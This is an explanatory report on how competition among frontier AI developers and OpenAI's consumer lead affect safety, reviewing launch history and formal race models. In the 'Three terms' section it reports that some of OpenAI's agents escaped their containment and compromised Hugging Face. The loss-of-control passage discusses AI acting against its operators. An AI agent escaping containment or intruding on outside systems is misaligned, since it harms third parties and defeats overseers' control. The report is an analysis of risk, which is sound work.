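# How Competition Among AI Developers and OpenAI's Consumer Lead Affect Frontier AI Safety

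## The developers, the products and the question

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and since late 2022 they have done so mainly by releasing products. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how this competition affects safety. Having more developers could increase haste and put dangerous systems in more hands, but it could also lead to more safety research and let customers switch away from a bad product. OpenAI's position complicates the question because its chatbot, ChatGPT, has far more individual users than any rival's, even though other companies match or beat its models.

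### From a research preview to a product race

OpenAI, then known mostly as a San Francisco research lab, put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022. In its launch post OpenAI (2022) offered the chatbot as a free "research preview" that would show the company the system's strengths and weaknesses. The post listed faults openly. The model sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI called the release a step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive models to the public so that developers and society can learn from their use. The model underneath was not especially new, since it came from a series that had finished training early that year. But more than a million people tried the chatbot within six days, as Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*

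That December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, and that Google researchers had developed the technique at the heart of OpenAI's product. They also described why Google might hesitate to release its own chatbot. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. Falsehoods or hate speech from a chatbot could also damage a brand that Google had spent decades building. A younger company had less advertising revenue and less of a reputation to lose.

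According to Grant and Metz, Google's management responded to ChatGPT's reception by declaring a "code red" and moving staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products before a conference in May 2023. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said that the phrase was not his but did not deny that someone had used it (Fortune, 2023). The Trust and Safety staff may have brought caution to the new products, or their transfer may have left protective work undone elsewhere.

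On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a small version of LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) promised it to selected testers first and to the public "in the coming weeks". The next day Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that January according to Fortune, presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. At the event, described in Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters, "The race starts today."

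Microsoft was betting on a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in users, data or revenue from releasing before rivals. Such an advantage may not exist. As Platformer pointed out at the time, Google came late to web search and benefited from watching the mistakes of Yahoo and Infoseek.

Google opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, six weeks after announcing it. The company hurried but still tested Bard first. About 80,000 employees had tried it by then, and Google had invited 10,000 outside testers. Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong," according to a memo quoted by Fortune.

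One day later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter described an "out-of-control race" and asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) counted more than 30,000 signatures and conceded that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

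Over these four months, companies changed their expectations of how much they would gain by releasing a chatbot and lose by waiting. The number of companies able to build a good one hardly changed, and Google could have released one earlier. The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of how hard they compete.

### Who competes in December 2026

Three American companies lead AI development: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. All three released new top models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from knowledge work, coding, science and general tests into a single score. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the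 #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

Some observers leave Google out of the leading group. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter comparing the companies, described the frontier as a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. That view had more support in late October, when those two companies held the top five places in the Artificial Analysis (2026) ranking and Google's best model scored 50 points. Google gained about ten points in three weeks, so rankings of this kind go out of date quickly.

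Several large American companies with different strategies trail them. Musk's xAI has merged with his rocket maker, SpaceX, and TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese overview from August 2026, counts xAI among the four main American rivals. Meta has released a very cheap model for repetitive tasks. Amazon has released a model that anyone can download, and Microsoft, still tied to OpenAI through its investment, is building its own models (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026). The main European contender is Mistral, in France.

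The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in the October ranking, the highest of any downloadable model, and Moonshot published its files shortly afterward. Alibaba has released many downloadable models but kept its newest model, Qwen4-Max, on its own servers.

How near the top a company must be to count as a frontier developer is a matter of judgement, and Moonshot is a borderline case. Apple is clearly not one, because selling AI is a separate business from training the most capable AI. Apple sells AI features to a very large number of people, but in January 2026 it announced that its future models would build on Google's Gemini.

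### Three terms

A *safety externality* is harm from an unsafe system that falls on people other than its developer, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. One example occurred in the summer of 2026, when some of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, so the incident affected its own work too. But Hugging Face suffered the intrusion and had no say in how carefully OpenAI had contained its agents.

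An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contrasts such releases with proprietary systems, whose developers keep the parameters private and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The difference matters for safety because the developer of a proprietary system can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

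*Lead time* is how long a follower needs to match the leader's current capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A developer can use its lead time to be more cautious. A company four months ahead of its closest rival can test a model for three more months and still release first, but a company two weeks ahead can do so only if the rival also waits. Only the lead over the closest rival matters here, so a company can be a year ahead of nearly all other developers and still have almost no time for extra testing.

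### Who gets hurt

Competition may affect different harms differently, and much confusion in this debate comes from treating "AI risk" as one quantity. In a 2024 open letter reported by Fortune (2024), a group of scientists warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of AI could lead to catastrophe. These two dangers have separate causes, and there is a third, more ordinary one.

The ordinary kind is harm to a product's own users, such as when a chatbot gives someone false medical advice or encourages a delusion. Competition has at least a chance of helping here, because a customer who notices the problem can switch to another product, and the developer loses money. But this depends on the customer noticing, and someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may prefer the worse product.

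When criminals misuse a model, they can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. People who browse the web cannot protect themselves from such attacks by choosing a more careful AI company. Attackers can choose which model to use, and they have an incentive to pick the least guarded one that is capable enough. Market pressure to treat paying customers with care may therefore do nothing to protect the people those customers attack.

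Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The Hugging Face intrusion was a limited case. A severe one could harm everyone, including the developer's own staff. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. This is a personal estimate, but it comes from a senior employee of a company that is building such systems. A developer that shares these fears has a strong motive to be careful. It may still take more risk than is good for the world, because it would collect much of the profit from success while the rest of humanity would bear most of the loss from failure. Customers put little pressure on developers to be careful, because they cannot see how well a chatbot's maker would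 contain a far more powerful system.

### Capability, revenue and users

"The leader in AI" can mean three things, and in December 2026 they do not all point to the same company.

Anthropic narrowly has the best claim to the lead in capability. Its first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking depends on running Claude Fable 5.2 at the highest setting for computing effort. At the next setting down, the leading models tie at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it poor at software engineering.

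Revenue has shifted faster. In 2025 OpenAI's annual revenue reached $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's. For 2026 Goldman Sachs, which was managing Anthropic's stock market listing, forecast $53 billion for Anthropic, against an expected $35 billion for OpenAI. These figures come from Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian version of a November 2026 article in The Economist, which attributes the reversal to AI agents for programming. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts all sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI leaves out the share that such partners keep.

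OpenAI's remaining clear lead is in consumer users. Many similar chatbots have appeared since 2022, but none has become more popular than ChatGPT. OpenAI can hold this lead while ranking second in both capability and revenue, because most individuals do not need the strongest model and many pay nothing. A software company, by contrast, may pay a great deal for a model that is slightly better at programming.

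OpenAI has also felt threatened, despite its lead. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff his own "code red" memo as Google's Gemini gained ground. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman promised a new model within a week and said ChatGPT itself still needed major improvements.

### The two questions

By September 2026, executives and researchers at the leading labs were using the language of the pause letter themselves. They described a race in which no lab could safely slow down alone, according to Axios. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries, saying that the United States could not pause because China would not.

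The first question is whether having many frontier developers makes dangerous outcomes more or less likely than having few. Each new company adds a place where an accident can happen. If it is close behind the leader, it also shortens the leader's lead, and if it is less careful than the others, it may give attackers a new option. It may also bring new safety methods, or expose a fault that an established company would have preferred to keep quiet. These effects can raise and lower risk in the same year, and the balance may differ for users' safety, misuse and loss of control.

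The second question is how OpenAI's consumer lead affects safety. A company with loyal users might be able to release later and test longer, or it might rush to defend a position it fears losing. Its users could expose failures that no laboratory test would find, but those failures would also hurt them. Habits that hundreds of millions of people form with one product could shape what they expect from every other AI product. It is uncertain whether any of this gives OpenAI influence over its rivals' behavior, since they can already build models as good as its own.

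## How the number of developers changes spending on safety

Several researchers have used formal models to study how the number of developers affects safety. They specify each developer's goals, options and knowledge of its rivals, then calculate how careful it will be. In some models, each additional developer makes the others less careful, while in others, two developers are more dangerous than five. The results differ mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a disaster and how a new developer affects the resources of existing ones.

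### A race with one winner

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

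Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 6, the gap between the most and least able possible teams is six times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. When µ is close to zero, ability hardly matters and the least careful team wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies that don't hate each other still have a high e if the winner takes most of the profit.

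In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the probability that its AI causes a disaster rises by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

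When the gain and loss are equal, the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Setting se/µ equal to 1/n gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team gains by reducing safety, so every team chooses full safety.

Lowering safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, the team is less likely to finish first, so its own carelessness is less likely to hurt it. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

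In some cases, the risk starts to rise only after the third team. With µ = 3 and e = 1, two or three teams all choose full safety, but adding a fourth raises the risk from zero to 25 percent. Because the formula multiplies enmity (e) by the number of teams (n), halving the enmity makes up for doubling the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared technology, joint projects and common aims as ways to reduce enmity. People who want to make such a race safer can therefore try to reduce what the losers stand to lose, as well as the number of teams.

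### What developers know about their rivals

The results change when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability c then chooses a safety level of s = c/K, where K = en − e + 1, and takes full precautions once its capability reaches K. Weaker teams take fewer precautions because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The overall risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above K.

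If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can catch up only by choosing a safety level of s − Δ. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The overall risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

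The table gives the risk of disaster under these formulas for two races. In the first, ability matters little and enmity is complete. In the second, ability matters a great deal and enmity is moderate.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | µ = 1, e = 1: five teams | µ = 6, e = 0.5: two teams | µ = 6, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
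| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, races between two teams and between five are both safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but five teams are safer than two when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues explain this exception in their paper but don't mention it in the abstract.

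This happens even though each team is less careful in the larger race. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so a team with a capability of 2 takes full precautions against one rival but only two thirds of them against four. But the most capable team still wins, so a disaster is possible only if every team's capability is below K. The chance of this is (1.5/6)², or about 6 percent, with two teams and (3/6)⁵, or about 3 percent, with five. When it happens, the best of five teams tends to be closer to K than the best of two, and so more careful. The average risk of disaster is then one third with two teams and one sixth with five, which makes the overall risk 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

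At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, and by then the risk has already fallen to about 5 percent. The advantage of having more teams also disappears if the teams find out about one another, because the winner's safety then depends on the gap between the top two teams, which shrinks as more teams enter. With µ = 6, the average gap is 2 points for two teams and 1 point for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor mergers. They note that splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and only if the new teams could forget what they knew about each other.

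Frontier developers in late 2026 are closest to the last row of the table. Independent testers publish scores for each new model, and the top three companies are close together. Companies hide their unreleased models, so some uncertainty remains. Here too, only the lead over the closest rival matters, so a company that enters in tenth place does not change how careful the leader is.

The original model is not enough to conclude that developers should keep their progress secret, because it assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes this assumption for a race between two competitors. It adds a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The rule used by Armstrong and colleagues corresponds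 to infinite decisiveness.

In the new version, public information about capabilities leads competitors to compete less if they learn they are far apart, and to cut corners if they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so public information tends to make other races safer. AI progress seems fairly unpredictable from one release to the next, which favors openness, though secrecy would be safer if a lead of weeks decided the race. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a later version of the work, applies the analysis to states.

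A developer can know how capable a rival is without knowing what it is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that participants in a race cannot react to one another if each chooses only once. In their model, each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. Past a certain point, each firm would like to stop, provided the other does too.

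If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would not advance. This upper limit also holds with more than two firms. If the firms learn of a stop only after a very long delay, both may race until a disaster occurs. If they observe each other quickly but imperfectly, they eventually stop, overshooting the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

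Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race to disaster even when neither is that type. Faster detection of a stop does not always help. A firm is more willing to stop first if its rival will soon notice and follow, but it also loses less by waiting for the rival to go first. Even so, the model gives a reason to make pauses visible, whether or not developers publish how capable their AI systems are.

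### When any developer can cause the disaster

In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, a losing team's carelessness harms nobody. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn changes this assumption and gets the opposite result about the number of developers. In his model, every developer ends up with a product and chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but if even one developer crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe hits them all.

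If there is no catastrophe, a developer with strength x wins the prize with probability xᵅ divided by the sum of the same term for all developers. The exponent α represents decisiveness. When α is near zero, all developers have about the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest almost always wins.

The developer with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for everybody, so a stricter developer gains nothing from its restraint and does better by loosening its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, therefore, all developers are equally loose, even if some care much less about winning. How loose they are depends on the developer that most wants to win.

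More developers make this race safer, once there are at least two. With many rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. The gain from loosening safety is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, and this falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five. The expected harm to the developer stays almost the same, because a catastrophe is as bad for it with one rival as with nine. In the race with one winner, more developers reduce safety, because the gain stays constant while the expected harm falls.

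Polborn gives an example in which risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen and the prize is worth a tenth of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe. With α = 3, the probability of catastrophe under his formula is 6.7 percent for two developers, 4.5 percent for five and 2.6 percent for ten. With α = 30, when a small advantage is likely to settle the contest, the figures are 42, 32 and 21 percent. A developer can therefore accept a large risk even though it would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning. A single developer has nobody to beat and would stay within the limits it knows to be safe, so the harm in this model begins when a second developer arrives.

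The encouraging figures on the number of developers describe only the safest of several possible equilibria. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a developer loses by keeping its restrictions when everyone else has dropped theirs. Polborn relies on developers coordinating on the safest equilibrium, which is presumably harder for ten companies than for two.

The other reason is that Polborn's model assumes all developers face the same hidden threshold, while real accidents may depend on a particular company's mistakes. Under a shared threshold, ten developers operating at a given level create no more risk than one. If each developer in the first example instead ran a separate risk of the size given above, and behaved no differently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about one in eight with two developers and one in five with five. These figures are not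 predictions, because developers would probably be more or less careful if their risks were separate. But they show that the added risk of an accident at each extra developer could easily cancel the benefit that Polborn found.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues from the University of Chicago this time found that more competition increased the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

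The most important comparison here holds the industry's total resources constant and divides them among more firms. For example, ten firms might each have a tenth of the available computing power and researchers, instead of two firms each having half. With more firms, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry then moves faster and spends less on safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

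In the model, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, because the risk of catastrophe has become so high. The firms keep racing anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

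Suppose, for illustration, that the firm that wins the race to AGI gains a prize worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 300, whoever causes it. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the winner can expect to gain 70 from the prize and lose 90 from the catastrophe, for a net loss of 20. A firm that lets a rival win can expect to lose 90. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would still rather win the race than lose it. At a 20 percent risk, winning would be worth 80 − 60 = 20.

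*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model. It describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. It also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. It proposes legal liability as a partial remedy. The kinds of failure that could destroy humanity could also cause smaller disasters for which a company would have to pay damages, so well-designed liability rules could discourage companies from risking either.

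These results help explain why some company leaders warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Such a firm could be honest about its fears and still refuse to slow down alone, so its public warnings are poor evidence of how it will behave.

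In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. When there are few firms, extra computing power or money can lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed. Beyond the critical number, extra resources can raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. This advice would be hard to apply because nobody knows the critical number for the real AI industry.

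A government could also enter the race. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that prioritizes safety over speed can improve the outcome in some conditions. It offers a safer route to AGI and can lead private firms to be more cautious, even though it adds a competitor.

The conclusion about dividing resources depends on the pool being fixed. That is plausible over a year or two for advanced chips and experienced researchers, since a new company has to take them from somebody. It is less plausible for money, since Amazon, for example, trains its own models with capital that OpenAI and Anthropic would not otherwise have had. Such an entrant increases both the number of firms and the total resources, so the result for a fixed pool does not give the combined effect on safety spending.

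### Experiments with people and language models

All these models assume that developers work out their best choice correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people recruited online behaved when they were paired in a simplified race, each playing a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

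Choosing Unsafe put a player's earnings at risk only if the player won or tied. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings, depending on the version of the game. A winner who chose it in half the rounds had half that chance.

These rules made a small amount of risk very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one chose Unsafe just once, that player would take the whole prize and could expect about 99 units, even in the 90 percent version. But if both chose Unsafe in every round of that version, each could expect only about 7 units.

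Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction, and people behaved almost identically at the two levels of risk. The researchers added the 10 percent version afterward. Behavior in that version differed, and the estimates point to more unsafe choices, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

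The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This resembles a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its precautions because its rivals do or might.

The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for first-round choices, and only barely (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed. Players' positions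 also depended on their own earlier choices, so it is difficult to separate the effect of position from players' existing habits. A new experiment that assigned positions at random would be a much better test.

The study did not test how the number of competitors affects safety, because every race had exactly two players. It also left out the safety externality, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin a stranger, or less careful if they did not bear the loss themselves.

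In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, but two small OpenAI language models made the decisions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, respectively. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew.

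This is not evidence that the number of companies has no effect, because the payments also changed with the size of the group. If everyone chose Safe, each company earned a third of a unit per round in a race of three, broke even in a race of four, and lost a fifth of a unit per round in a race of five. The prompts also became longer, and there were no matching two-company races for comparison.

Wording influenced the models' choices much more than group size did. When Pham and colleagues told the models what attitude to risk the company's executive had, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 points for GPT-5-nano and 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano. It is also unclear whether models like these understand the game. In a check on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent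 of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Choices made with such a poor grasp of their effects are a weak guide to what boards and executives would do. Neither experiment tested how the number of developers affects real decision makers.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The market for chatbots and AI agents has never had a single winner. Several companies earn billions from it, and the technical lead has changed hands repeatedly. If being slightly ahead brings only a slightly larger share of the profits, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety. In both Emery and colleagues' model and Polborn's, risk generally falls as races become less decisive.

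When companies can share the market, the stakes of the race are lower, but many companies' systems are in use at once, and even a company that loses the race can cause harm. Emery and colleagues tested this by letting the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. The greater their effect, the more dangerous the race became. Losers tend to be the weaker competitors, which take more risks, and each side has a reason to leave safety work to the other.

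The assumption of a single winner may fit the future better than the present. Some developers expect AI that can do AI research by itself, and the first company to have it might gain a permanent lead. If executives believe this, they may act as if only one company can win, even while several share the market, because their choices depend on the prize they expect.

A second shared assumption is that safety work slows a company down. Some of it clearly does, such as extra months of testing. Other safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so a company would do it however much competition it faced. Carelessness can also cause delays, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the models described here allow only two outcomes, success and catastrophe, so they miss the smaller accidents that set a careless company back and may teach it something. They also leave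 out that a company might hold back to learn from a rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, includes this possibility in a model of two firms choosing when to deploy.

The third assumption is that the teams are alike. Armstrong and colleagues let them differ in capability but give every team the same enmity toward the others. Real developers have different owners, finances and beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Polborn's formula can show how much such differences matter. In his example with α = 3, two developers face a 6.7 percent risk of catastrophe. Adding a third lowers the risk to 6.1 percent if it values the prize as they do, but raises it to 11.1 percent if it values the prize twice as much, because the other two loosen their restrictions to keep up.

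## How rivalry affects release dates and testing

After training a model, a developer has to decide how long to test it before release. Testing can uncover dangers, but it also gives rivals time to release first. A recent economic model predicts when competition will lead companies to make this decision badly, and reporters have examined several launches where OpenAI faced it.

### Two companies and two periods

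In a model that Choi and colleagues published in May 2026, two identical companies each have an AI system and two periods in which to release it. Each system is unsafe with probability λ, and neither company knows whether its own is. A company alone on the market earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the company pays L in legal liability while society bears the rest of the harm. If both companies are on the market, each gets half the profit from a safe system or pays half of L for an unsafe one.

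If a company releases its system in the first period, everybody learns whether the system is safe, and the company withdraws it if it is not. A company that waits uses the first period for private testing. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β. If half of all systems are unsafe and the test catches 90 percent of those, a clean result lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

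The model also includes ρ, which measures how closely the companies' risks are correlated. Developers that build models in similar ways may make the same mistakes, so a company that waits can learn about its own system from what happens to its rival's. Another quantity, k, is the market share that an early releaser keeps if its rival releases in the second period. It is always more than half because Choi and colleagues assume a first-mover advantage, which they attribute partly to the data a company collects from users.

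They compare the decisions of two rival companies with what the same companies would do to maximize their combined profit. They define a race to the bottom as a case in which both release in the first period, although the companies would earn more in total if both waited.

### A worked example

Suppose that λ is one half, L is 1.2, both periods count equally and the risks are perfectly correlated, so either both systems are safe or neither is. If both companies release immediately, there is a 50 percent chance that each earns half the market in both periods, for a total of 1, and a 50 percent chance that each pays 0.6 and withdraws. Each company's expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. If both wait and the test is perfect, they release only safe systems and share the market for one period, so each company's expected payoff is 0.25.

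The table gives one company's expected payoff, calculated from the formulas of Choi and colleagues, for three combinations of first-mover advantage and test quality.

| What the companies do in the first period | Early releaser keeps 80%, perfect test | Early releaser keeps 65%, perfect test | Early releaser keeps 55%, test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It releases, its rival waits | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
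| It waits, its rival releases | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| Both wait | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.193 |

When a company that releases early keeps 80 percent of the market, it does better by releasing immediately, whether or not its rival waits. Both companies therefore release immediately and earn 0.20 each, although each would have earned 0.25 if both had waited.

At 65 percent, a company prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to release if it expects its rival to release. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore equilibria, but both companies are worse off if both release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait would prevent it, because neither company wants to release alone. At 80 percent, such a promise would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

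With a perfect test, the outcome depends on the gain from releasing first and the expected loss from selling an untested system in the first period. The gain is the probability that both systems are safe, multiplied by the market share that the early releaser keeps above one half. If it keeps 80 percent of the market, the gain is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The expected loss is 0.1 for a company that releases alone, but 0.05 for each company if both release, because they split the market. A gain between 0.05 and 0.1 therefore produces the fear of missing out, and a larger gain makes both companies release in any case.

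Similar technology makes such a race more likely. If the risks in the example were independent, the chance that both systems are safe would fall from a half to a quarter. The gain from going first at 80 percent would drop to 0.075, so both companies would release only if each expected the other to.

Companies may not share the loss, because a dangerous model could do as much damage with half the users. If every company with an unsafe product bore the full loss of 1.2, releasing together would be worth −0.1 to each. A company that expected its rival to release would then wait, even with the 80 percent advantage, and only one of them would release early.

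### When each waits for the other

In the last column, the first-mover advantage is small and the test misses one unsafe system in ten. A company earns most when its rival releases first, because the rival's experience shows for certain whether the company's own system is safe. So both companies wait, and each earns 0.193 instead of the 0.20 it could have earned if they had released together. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry."

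It is insufficient only from the companies' point of view. They also show that society is better off when neither company releases in the first period, if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally. Under those conditions, each company's temptation to wait for its rival to experiment helps protect the public.

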